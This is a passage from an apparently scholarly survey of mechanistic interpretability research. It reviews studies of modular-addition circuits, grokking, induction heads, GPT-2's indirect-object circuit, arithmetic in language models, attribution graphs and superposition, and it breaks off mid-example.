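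They base it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which says that you can recover a number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the first remainder is 3, the number could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If the second remainder is 10, the number could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. In the networks, each frequency acts like one of these divisions. Its neurons respond to a set of candidates that includes the right answer, and the output layer adds up the responses, so only the right answer gets support from every frequency. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, so the sets are approximate and contain numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle.

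A description this abstract could fit too many networks to say anything useful about them. McCracken and colleagues avoid this by deriving how many frequencies a network needs. Let n be the modulus and suppose the network picks m frequencies at random. With probability at least ρ, the right answer then beats every other by more than δm, provided that:

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

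For a modulus of n = 113, with ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough, and a modulus ten times larger needs only eight. In trained networks of all the main designs, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. A middle-level theory needs regularities like this that hold across architectures, although this one covers only one task.

One-layer networks without a trainable embedding were an exception, using about n/2 frequencies, the maximum. Adding a layer or a trainable embedding sharply reduced the number, and McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why.

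Some of the same researchers later argued that the clock and the pizza are alike in detail too. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the inputs to the MLP neurons in two networks that Zhong's team had published, one of each kind. In both, the inputs for a given frequency formed the flat disc expected of a pizza. Across hundreds of new networks, the two designs barely differed in which pairs of numbers activated their neurons most. A third design, which keeps the two inputs separate, produced the surface of a doughnut, though the disc is a projection of that surface. The researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

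Two networks can share a geometry at one layer and still compute differently, and Zhong's measurements distinguished these two networks' outputs. Whether they use the same algorithm therefore still depends on the level at which we describe them.

### Two readings of permutation networks

A similar dispute arose over networks that combine permutations, or ways of rearranging a list. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in turn.

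*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that the networks represent each permutation as a matrix and multiply the matrices. This would extend the clock algorithm, since a rotation can also be written as a matrix. Stander, Yu and colleagues trained networks in the same way for *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in one trivial case. They concluded that neurons sort permutations into cosets, which are sets such as "all permutations that put card 2 in place 5". Knowing which of the 25 combinations of card and place hold is enough to identify any permutation.

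Each neuron in these networks adds a number for the first permutation to a number for the second, and the two cancel exactly when the combined permutation belongs to the neuron's coset. If this account is right, reversing the sign of both numbers should preserve accuracy, while reversing only one should destroy it. Accuracy stayed at 100% when both signs were reversed and fell to 0% when only one was. Stander and colleagues also predicted that the networks would perform better if their non-linear function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, were replaced with the absolute value, because the original function discards useful information. The change reduced the loss by a factor of about 5,000,000, even though the networks had been trained with the original function.

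*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) showed that both teams had described real properties of the same neurons. For example, if four cards are the corners of a tetrahedron, each permutation of the cards corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron, which can be written as a matrix. A neuron that tracks where one corner goes measures a property of this matrix, as the first team thought. It also gives the same value for all six permutations that send the corner to the same place, and these six form a coset, as the second team thought. Neither team had explained precisely how the neurons combine to give the answer.

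Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by turning it into a mathematical proof about each network. They used it to build an idealised network so symmetrical that checking one input establishes its accuracy on all of them. They then calculated how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. For example, if the right answer leads by 5 in the idealised network and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right. The real network's accuracy is guaranteed to be at least the share of inputs for which this holds.

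Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five items. The coset explanation alone guaranteed only 0% accuracy. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. For many of the others the guarantee was worthless, and when they inspected the networks, they found that 45 of the 100 departed from the explanation. They therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained. A worthless guarantee does not prove an explanation wrong, because the calculation may be too pessimistic, but here it led them to gaps they would otherwise have missed.

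They also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, and the results again seemed to support that explanation. Interventions can therefore appear to confirm a false explanation, as the formal results on identification suggest.

Their account also explains why networks had learned one kind of matrix representation far more often than another of the same size. The common kind needs at least five vectors and the rare kind at least ten. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so the minimum is 25 neurons for the common kind and 100 for the rare kind. Ranking all the representations by this minimum gave the same order as ranking them by how often networks learned them, so a single principle, that circuits needing fewer neurons form more often, covers many outcomes.

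### Grokking

Nanda's network answered all its training pairs correctly early on but did badly on pairs it hadn't been trained on. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those pairs rose quickly to almost 100%. This kind of delayed improvement is called grokking. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, recount that a researcher discovered grokking after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

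From the outside, the network seems to learn the rule all at once. Since Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for traces of it earlier. They took copies of the network saved during training and kept only the five frequencies in the output, to see how well the rotation algorithm worked alone. They also removed only those frequencies, to see how well the network performed without it.

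During the first 1,400 passes, the network did well on its training pairs even without the five frequencies, so it must have memorised the answers. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its performance on new pairs hardly changed, but removing the frequencies did more and more damage because the rotation algorithm was gradually taking over. The sudden improvement on new pairs came only after that, as the network lost its memorised answers, which had been interfering with the algorithm.

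Weight decay, a training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, drives this process by favouring solutions that work with small weights. The rotation algorithm needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, these networks did not grok.

This explanation has led to successful predictions. Memorising takes more weight for every additional training pair, but the rotation algorithm takes the same amount however many pairs there are. There should therefore be a critical amount of training data below which memorising takes less weight. Varma and colleagues reasoned in 2023 that a network that had already generalised would go back to memorising if trained further on a small enough set, and that near the critical amount it would generalise only partly. Their experiments confirmed both effects, as *Understanding AI from the Inside*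 (2026) reports in a survey of the field.

It is harder to explain why training produces circles and frequencies at all. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied two-layer networks in which each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies. They proved that one frequency comes to dominate each neuron because it grows exponentially faster than the others. This is the frequency that starts out strongest and has the best match between the neuron's input and output weights, so in principle its identity can be predicted from the weights before training. The proof makes simplifying assumptions, mainly about the non-linear function, but the same patterns appeared in ordinary networks.

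*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this analysis describes the weights in terms of frequencies from the start, and so assumes that frequencies are the right description for modular addition. A complete theory would derive the frequencies from statistics of the training data. The paper tries to do this by deriving the largest terms in the gradient from the data, and then the frequencies from those terms.

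A theory of how networks compute evidently has to account for the structure of the task. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points out that studies of modular addition have repeatedly found the network's possible answers arranged on a two-dimensional circle. According to neural collapse, a well-known general account of trained classifiers, the network should instead spread the answers as far apart as it can, which would take 112 dimensions for 113 answers.

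Some evidence also suggests that the algorithm is present long before it works. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), networks trained on data with many wrong answers reached only 0.4% accuracy. The researchers extracted the positions of the waves in these networks' weights and used them to build idealised networks, which scored 95.8%. They conclude that grokking sharpens an algorithm that was already there. However, they supplied the form of the idealised networks themselves, so the result shows that the failing networks contained the right wave positions, but not that they were using them to add.

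### Induction heads

The closest equivalent in language models is the formation of induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Induction heads carry out the search in the "wug" example, which takes two attention heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "zoped" records that "wug" came before. When "wug" appears again, the second head attends to the position with that record and raises the score of "zoped".

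Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They called this in-context learning, using the term more broadly than for learning a task from examples. In models with at least two layers, this measure rose abruptly early in training, and induction heads formed in the same short period. One-layer models, which cannot form the two-step circuit, showed no such change.

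Because the two events could coincide without one causing the other, the team altered the architecture so that a single head could use both a token and the one before it. One-layer models then formed induction heads and showed the abrupt improvement, and in deeper models both happened earlier than they had without the alteration. This is evidence that the alteration caused the change in in-context learning, but it could have done so by some route other than induction heads.

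The most direct evidence came from removing individual heads. In small models made only of attention layers, removing induction heads eliminated most of the in-context learning. In small models that also had MLPs, the removals showed that induction heads contributed to in-context learning, but it was less certain whether they accounted for most of it. The team did not remove heads from its large models, which had up to 13 billion weights, so the evidence there was correlational.

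Kelly calls the link between induction heads and in-context learning causal without distinguishing small models from large ones. The claim is justified for small models. For large models, Olsson and colleagues showed that induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves. We would expect this if the heads caused the improvement, but also if something else caused both.

### Predicting which strategy a network adopts

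None of this predicts which of several workable strategies a network will learn. Park, Lubana and colleagues studied this in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024). They trained small transformers on sequences of symbols and varied the number of different random processes used to generate them. Each sequence came from one process, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one.

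A network could succeed by recognising which training process had produced a sequence, or by estimating the probabilities afresh from the sequence. It could do either by counting single symbols or pairs of neighbouring symbols, which makes four strategies. Networks trained on few processes came to rely on recognition, while those trained on many relied on estimation. With an intermediate number of processes, some networks first learned to estimate and then switched to recognition, so their ability to handle new processes appeared and later faded.

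Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, proposed a formula for such changes. One of their tasks was to predict draws from urns that contain different mixtures of coloured balls. A memorising strategy considers only the urns in the training data, while a generalising strategy considers every possible mixture. They treated the network's output as a weighted average of the two strategies' predictions, with weights that depend on these odds:

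log odds of memorising = γN^(1 − α) × (L_G − L_M) − (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps. L_G and L_M are the losses of the generalising and memorising strategies on the training data, and K_G and K_M measure how complex each strategy is. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the transformers' outputs.

Memorising gives a lower loss on the training data but is more complex, because it has to store every urn. Early in training N is small, so complexity matters more than loss and the network generalises. As N grows, the difference in loss matters more and the network may switch to memorising. With more urns, memorising becomes more complex and its advantage in loss shrinks, so the switch comes later. If additional urns double the difference in complexity and halve the difference in loss, N^(1 − α) must be four times as large before the network switches. If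 α is 0.5, that takes 16 times as many steps.

The formula matched the transformers' predictions almost perfectly throughout training, in this task and two others, without any information about their weights. It is the closest this literature comes to the kind of predictive theory Kelly wants, because it relates the strategy a network adopts to the data and the length of training. It also partly meets the requirement on sudden emergence, because it implies when a network should change strategy and how a change in the data would delay the switch.

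The researchers had to supply the candidate strategies, so the formula cannot reveal new ones. It also describes only outputs, so it does not show which circuits produce the weighted average.

### Sudden changes and the choice of metric

Some apparent jumps come from how researchers measure performance. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all five of its digits are right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 90%, its score rises from 3% to 59%. Nanda and colleagues mention a related finding that, as large language models grow, their scores on many benchmarks jump while their loss falls smoothly.

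This cannot be the whole explanation of grokking, because the loss on new pairs also falls suddenly, and loss has no threshold for a correct answer. It cannot fully explain induction heads either, because their formation produces a visible bump in the loss curve. Yet other quantities changed gradually over the same period, such as the performance of Nanda's network when only its five frequencies were kept. A theory of emergence has to specify which quantities change abruptly and which do not. For modular addition, the competition between memorised answers and the rotation algorithm accounts for the difference reasonably well.

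Nanda and colleagues could define their measures only after analysing the finished network, and they acknowledge that they had no general way to predict when the transition would happen. Someone training a new network on an unfamiliar task would not know which frequencies or other quantities to watch.

### From small networks to language models

Stander and colleagues note that they had the advantages of a small network, access to every possible input and a task that mathematicians have studied thoroughly. They still found the work difficult, and reached a different conclusion from the team before them. Researchers who study language models have none of these advantages. They cannot go through every possible text, and for most of what a model does, no mathematical theory suggests what the algorithm might look like.

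Each small network also learns only one task, so it can use all its weights for that task. A language model learns addition along with everything else in its training text, and may add by a mixture of methods that would be wasteful in a network trained only to add. Finding out whether large models use anything like the rotation algorithm requires examining them directly.

Small networks and language models also train under different conditions. Nanda's network trained on the same few thousand pairs 40,000 times, which made memorising easy and left a long delay before it generalised. When the researchers gave networks enough of the possible pairs, the delay disappeared, and performance on training pairs and new pairs improved together. Language models train on much of their text only once or a few times. Memorising and generalising may still compete in them, but the timing in small networks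 is a poor guide to when a language model will acquire an ability.

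## Circuits traced in working language models

A model trained on general text uses the same weights to add, choose names and write verse, so anyone looking for the procedure behind one of these abilities has to separate it from everything else the model does. Wang, Variengien and colleagues made the first detailed attempt in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They studied GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

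### The indirect-object circuit

The task was to supply the next name in text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average gap was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

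A short procedure is enough for the task:

1. Find all the names in the sentence.
2. Discard any name that appears twice.
3. Output the name that is left.

Wang and colleagues concluded that 26 attention heads in seven classes carry out this procedure. They found the heads by path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, none repeated. They then replaced one head's output with its value from the second run, but only along the paths to a chosen destination, and measured how much the right name's lead shrank. They began with the heads that directly affect the output and worked backwards to the heads that influence those.

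Duplicate token heads at the second "John" find the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads, working with previous token heads, get the same information in a different way. Four S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John) move this information to the end of the sentence, where it keeps three name mover heads from attending to "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" instead and copy that name to the output. Two negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps because less confident predictions reduce the loss when the model is wrong. The seventh class consists of eight backup name movers.

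The team also tested what information the heads pass on. Altering the recorded position reduced the right name's lead by at least 88% as much as disrupting the S-inhibition heads themselves. When the team changed the names but kept the positions, the effect was less than 8% as large. The early heads therefore mainly pass on where the repeated name first occurred rather than which name it was. This finding concerns the representation the procedure uses, so it belongs to the algorithmic level.

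To measure how much of the behaviour the circuit covers, the team replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with unrelated names. The right name's lead over the wrong one was still 87% as large as before. The MLPs ran as usual, and the model could not do the task without the ones after the first layer, so the 87% depends partly on computation that the explanation leaves out.

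A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model, with a lead that differed by only about 3%. But a stricter test showed that it was a worse account of the model than the 26-head circuit. The team removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. The 26-head circuit stayed close to the full model when they removed random heads or whole classes of heads, while the smaller one did not. When the team searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove, the 26-head circuit also failed. Its lead differed from the full model's by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original lead, so heads outside the circuit can matter a great deal once certain heads inside it are gone.

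The procedure also led to the correct prediction that a model that discards repeated names should struggle when both names repeat. The team inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit. The result is still stronger evidence for the procedure than another measurement on the original sentences would be, because the team had not used sentences with this structure to find the heads.

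### Removing a part and knowing its role

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the heads that normally write the answer, the right name's lead fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. This result complicates Kelly's claims that the circuit is "causally necessary" and that removing the relevant heads eliminates the behaviour.

The backup heads are among the 26, so removing the whole circuit would do more damage. But the 87% figure comes from the opposite experiment, in which the team kept the circuit and disabled the other heads. This shows that the 26 heads are nearly sufficient, given the MLPs, but not that they are necessary. A later result by Chen and colleagues is closest to Kelly's claim. They removed one set of connections and reduced GPT-2 to roughly guessing on such sentences.

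In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate three claims that are easy to confuse. A part is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs, and the mechanism's organisation is the way these roles depend on one another.

The name movers show why it takes different evidence to establish whether a head matters and what it does. Removing them has little effect, so that test alone would suggest they hardly matter. To identify their role, the team passed names through each head's weights and checked whether the same name came out among the five highest-scoring tokens. It did more than 95% of the time for the name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

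Removing a part can also make it seem more important than it is. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region stopped the birds from singing properly, but permanently damaging it impaired their singing only temporarily. The sudden silencing had also disrupted other regions that receive signals from the silenced one.

To learn how a circuit's parts are organised, researchers need to disable them both separately and together. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, activity in both halves of part of its motor cortex predicts the movement. Experimenters briefly silenced one half, and its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Neither experiment alone would have shown that each half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Researchers could make a similar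 comparison in GPT-2 by removing the name movers alone, the backups alone, and then both.

The backups are also relevant to whether the algorithm is distinct from the parts that run it. Without the name movers, the model still outputs the remaining name, but it uses different heads. Before the removal, only four of these eight heads behaved much like name movers. Two others copied both names about equally, one favoured "John" and one seemed to follow the subjects of clauses. The description "output the remaining name" therefore still fits the step after the removal, but a more detailed description would have to change.

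### Addition as a test case

Arithmetic is a natural test of whether a language model has an algorithm or a collection of tricks, because people know what an algorithm for addition looks like. Two teams studied overlapping sets of models and seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave four models prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Activation patching showed that a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLPs in the middle and late layers produce the answer. In Llama 3 8B, this circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by the right answer's score when the team replaced all other activations with their averages.

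The team then found that about 200 neurons per layer in these MLPs, or 1.5%, were enough to do the arithmetic. Many responded to a simple pattern. One neuron was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of all the numbers in that range. Others responded when a number in the prompt was even or fell within a certain range. Each neuron has a small effect, but the effects add up. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another those of numbers ending in 8, and a third those of numbers from 140 to 165. The only number whose score all three raise is 158, the right answer.

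An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the 3,200 neurons most important to each operation to types like these. Disabling all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fit the type by an average of 29 percentage points, from a starting point of 95%, and generally lowered it less on other problems. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than on memorised sums or a robust algorithm.

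Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. They argue that all three models use a form of the clock algorithm found in small networks. The models represent a number by its position on a generalised helix, which combines a line with four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

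To add 27 and 45, a model could add their angles on each circle. On the circle that repeats every 10, 27 is at seven-tenths of a turn and 45 is at five-tenths. They add up to one full turn and two-tenths, so the last digit of the answer is 2. On the circle that repeats every 100, the sum is at 72 hundredths of a turn. The neighbouring answers 71 and 73 are only 3.6° from 72 on that circle, but they are 36° away on the circle that repeats every 10, and on the opposite side of the circle for odd and even numbers. 72 and 172 are at the same point on all three circles but at different points on the line.

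The researchers tested whether the models use this representation by running a sum with the wrong first number and replacing that number's activation with the helix formula's value for the right one. In GPT-J, the right answer's score rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the right number's real activation and 3.09 when they used a formula made of powers of the number. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the formula could not fit just any arrangement.

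In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two numbers to the final position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into the answer. When the researchers set all but about 1% of the model's neurons to their average values, the model could still solve 80% of the problems. When they also replaced the inputs to the remaining neurons with a formula based on the helix, the model kept roughly 75% of that performance.

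Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns the helices for the two numbers into the helix for their sum. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities behind the clock algorithm. But they would need to isolate that step to distinguish the clock algorithm from alternatives such as the pizza algorithm, which some small networks use to get from the same kind of input to the same answer. Their evidence that the model represents numbers as helices is therefore stronger than their evidence that it adds them with the clock algorithm.

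### Whether the two accounts of addition conflict

Both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference between models cannot explain the disagreement. Much of it arises because Nikankin and colleagues describe neurons, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the vectors that the neurons read and write. For example, Nikankin and colleagues treat a neuron that responds to sums ending in 2 as a heuristic, but in Kantamneni and Tegmark's account the same neuron responds to a position on the circle on which numbers repeat every 10.

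A collection of heuristics can also form an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues described modular addition in small networks in almost the same terms, as overlapping sets of candidate answers, and called it an algorithm because a rule governs which sets the network uses and how many it needs. The heuristics in language models may also form an algorithm if a similar rule governs them.

The helix suggests such a rule. If the neurons read from it, their responses should consist mainly of waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers, and a neuron that detects multiples of 7 should be rare. A bag of heuristics could contain any pattern that helped during training. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the four periods were the most common in GPT-J's important neurons, which favours the helix explanation of addition.

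The evidence is weaker for other operations. When the problem was to multiply a number by 1.5, inserting the helix raised the right answer's score by 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the real activation. A general-purpose summary of the activations with the same number of dimensions also did better than the helix. Nikankin and colleagues studied all four basic operations and found that about 45% of the neurons important for each operation were specific to that operation. They regard wave-like features as one part of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the clock may be one of several methods the model uses together, so the two teams disagree less than the titles of their papers imply.

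The models' mistakes don't show which account is right either. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98%. A robust algorithm shouldn't fail on one sum in five, but a correct procedure using slightly inaccurate angles might. Nikankin and colleagues found that problems the model got wrong involved more heuristic neurons than those it got right, but these neurons contributed slightly less to the right answer's score. Both accounts are compatible with this result.

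They also tracked the heuristics through the training of Pythia-6.9B. The neurons that make up the final mechanism appeared gradually, and at each earlier stage those already present accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. The team found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an older mechanism. This looks very different from grokking, where a network first memorises its answers and later stops relying on them. But the comparison starts at training step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint they tested where the model was good at arithmetic, so it could have missed a sudden change before then.

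### Attribution graphs

All these studies started from a chosen task. An attribution graph starts from one prompt and traces whatever contributed to the model's next token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how their team at Anthropic builds one:

1. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs with a large set of features, of which only a few are active at once. A feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. Training penalises both errors in the imitation and the use of many features.
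2. They put the transcoder in place of the MLPs, which gives a replacement model. For the prompt under study, they add a correction wherever the imitation is wrong and hold the attention patterns at their original values. The result gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. A feature with an activation of 4 and a connection of weight 0.5 contributes 2, and the contributions to a feature add up to its input.
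4. They delete the features and connections that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the items in the graph while losing 20% of the behaviour it explained.

A graph can still have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections at this point, so researchers group related features by hand. They treat the result as a hypothesis and test it on the original model by suppressing or boosting the features.

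Without the corrections in the second step, the replacement model is much less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues tested a replacement for an 18-layer model on varied text, using only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The corrections make the outputs match on any one prompt, but nobody can interpret them, and the two models may still produce the same output through different mechanisms.

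The method also doesn't explain why attention goes where it does. In the sentence about Mary and John, the S-inhibition heads change what the name movers attend to. An attribution graph would take that attention pattern as given, so it could show information about "Mary" flowing to the output but would not explain the main step in the procedure, which is how the name movers come to attend to "Mary" rather than "John".

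*Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a further problem. In a small logical network whose computation the researchers knew, a cross-layer transcoder represented a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps. It produced the right output through the wrong steps, and the penalty on using many features encouraged this error. The post also gives preliminary evidence that, in real language models, transcoders that each cover one layer sometimes imply a very different circuit from cross-layer ones. This matters especially for multi-step reasoning, where the number of steps is part of the claim.

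### Planning and parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin".

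The team tested this chain in the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. But the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step reasoning runs alongside a shortcut.

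In the best-known result, the model received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and wrote a rhyming second line that ended in "rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the second line began, although they had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed these features and activated one for "green", the probabilities for the last word changed, but only if they intervened at the line break.

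A model trained to predict the next token can evidently compute something about a word several tokens away. Kelly's requirement on the use of representations applies to cases like this, because the same feature affects the output at one position but not at others. A theory would have to predict at which positions the feature has an effect.

Lindsey and colleagues found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words. They estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples as success cases and a biased sample, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The examples are good evidence that multi-step procedures and planning exist, but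 they provide little information about how often a model uses them.

The mixture of a two-step path and a shortcut fits a hierarchy of mechanisms proposed by Beckmann and Queloz. Verbatim memory, word statistics and shallow heuristics are near the bottom, and compact circuits that unify many facts are at the top. Higher mechanisms do not replace lower ones, so Beckmann and Queloz think we should ask which mechanisms handle a given task in a given model, not where language models as a class belong in the hierarchy.

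The same could be true of addition, with a clock-like procedure and cruder heuristics both contributing to a single answer. Whether a model contains a particular algorithm would then be a matter of degree. The algorithm could account for most but not all of the model's answers on a task, and researchers would need to report what share it accounts for.

### Procedures that outlast their parts

If an algorithm is more than a summary of particular heads and neurons, it should sometimes stay the same when those change. Hu and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Tigges and colleagues and by Merullo and colleagues, as evidence that the algorithms circuits carry out remain relatively consistent across training, tasks and model sizes, even when the components that implement them change.

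This favours a distinct algorithmic level. A description that only listed heads would have to change whenever one head took over another's job, and it would miss what had stayed the same. Different circuit diagrams are also not enough to show that two models compute differently.

How much of the procedure stays the same across models depends on how abstractly researchers describe it and which models they compare. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affected the choice of name. But some of these heads did not attend to either name, which suggests a more complex procedure than in the smaller model. On the same task, Sun and Toneva found high similarity within the GPT-2 and Pythia families but little similarity between the two families.

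Arithmetic provides some evidence across model families. Kantamneni and Tegmark found helices in all three models they studied, which come from two developers, although the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two. All three models treat each number below 100 as a single token. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, splits numbers into single digits and must therefore need extra steps to combine them.

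These observations suggest how a theory could predict a model's internal procedures before researchers examine the model. The circles that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers probably reflect the decimal system in the training text. If so, a model trained on text that uses base 12 should develop circles that repeat every 12 numbers and perhaps every 2, 3, 4 or 6. A model that reads numbers one digit at a time should need an additional mechanism for carrying.

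### How local mechanisms combine

Kelly writes that composition is the one of the four requirements that research on circuits has been least able to satisfy.

The experiment with Dallas and California is the clearest success so far. The model's method for finding a capital worked on a state the researchers had inserted, so the two steps combined predictably. But when the inserted features represented a place other than a US state, the researchers sometimes had to activate them more strongly before the answer changed. A principle of composition would need to predict how strongly, perhaps from how similar the inserted features are to those the next step normally receives.

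The indirect-object circuit shows why such a principle is hard to find. Induction heads usually raise the score of the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In this circuit, other heads use the induction heads' output to detect that "John" is a repeat and to locate where the name first appeared. The effect of a part therefore depends on which other parts use its output, and a catalogue that listed one function for each head would give the wrong prediction here. The sentences that repeated "Mary" showed a similar limit, because the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary". Wang and colleagues had not seen this in the original sentences and could not fully explain it.

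Researchers can look beyond single prompts by studying the replacement model's weights directly, since these are the same for every input. Ameisen and colleagues found the weights often harder to interpret than the graphs for individual prompts, because connections interfere with one another. They did use the weights to understand how a model adds small numbers. But a narrow, regular task like this is the easiest case, and composition is hardest where many different mechanisms interact.

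Kelly also cites a 2025 proposal by He, Zheng and colleagues to describe whole language models as systems of modular circuits. If a model consisted of modules that did the same job wherever they appeared, researchers could study each one once and predict many behaviours from their combinations. But as the induction heads show, a part can appear in two circuits and serve a different purpose in each, so reusable modules would also need stable functions, or rules for how their functions change.

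Another approach is to train models whose circuits have fewer ways to interact. In a weight-sparse transformer, developers force most of the weights to be zero during training, so each part connects to only a few others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* groups this method with others that make models interpretable by design. Leo Gao's team at OpenAI used it to get the very small circuits he cites in defence of ambitious interpretability.

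Circuits that small make it practical to check every connection between two mechanisms, but they are evidence about what a transformer learns under an unusual constraint. An ordinary model is not pushed to keep its mechanisms apart, and may do the same task by combining many overlapping ones. Researchers could test whether the results carry over by swapping internal values in an ordinary model to check whether it uses the algorithm found in a sparse one.

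Researchers can already make some of these comparisons for ordinary models with attribution graphs. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have re-implemented the method, including for open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Independent teams can therefore look for the same mechanism in different models, or build graphs for one model with different transcoders and check whether the graphs match.

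The coverage figures for circuits, 87% for choosing names and 96% for arithmetic, each describe one narrow task, on inputs that the researchers selected because the model usually or always got them right. They do not measure how circuits work together. Two circuits could each have near-perfect coverage, and researchers might still be unable to say what happens when a prompt needs both. Researchers could test this by combining two behaviours they have already explained, such as choosing a name and adding two numbers, and predicting the model's errors before running it.

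## Internal representations and attempts to derive them from training data

The column method of addition works on digits, so any description of it has to mention them. Similarly, to describe a language model's procedures, researchers have to decide which parts of its activity to treat as units.

The simplest candidate for the unit of representation is the single neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts that in 2015 researchers found neurons in recurrent networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. But one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a variable may be encoded only in the joint activity of many neurons. For example, researchers can still decode what an animal's task requires from its prefrontal cortex after excluding every neuron that responds selectively to that requirement. Hu and colleagues cite this result and advise researchers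 to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test. For language models, the other main candidates are single directions in the activations, larger subspaces, and curves within those subspaces.

### Superposition

A network can encode more features than its activations have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, so that we can draw it as a point in a plane, and the network has to encode three features. It can give each feature an arrow of length 1 and spread the arrows 120° apart:

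- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.866)
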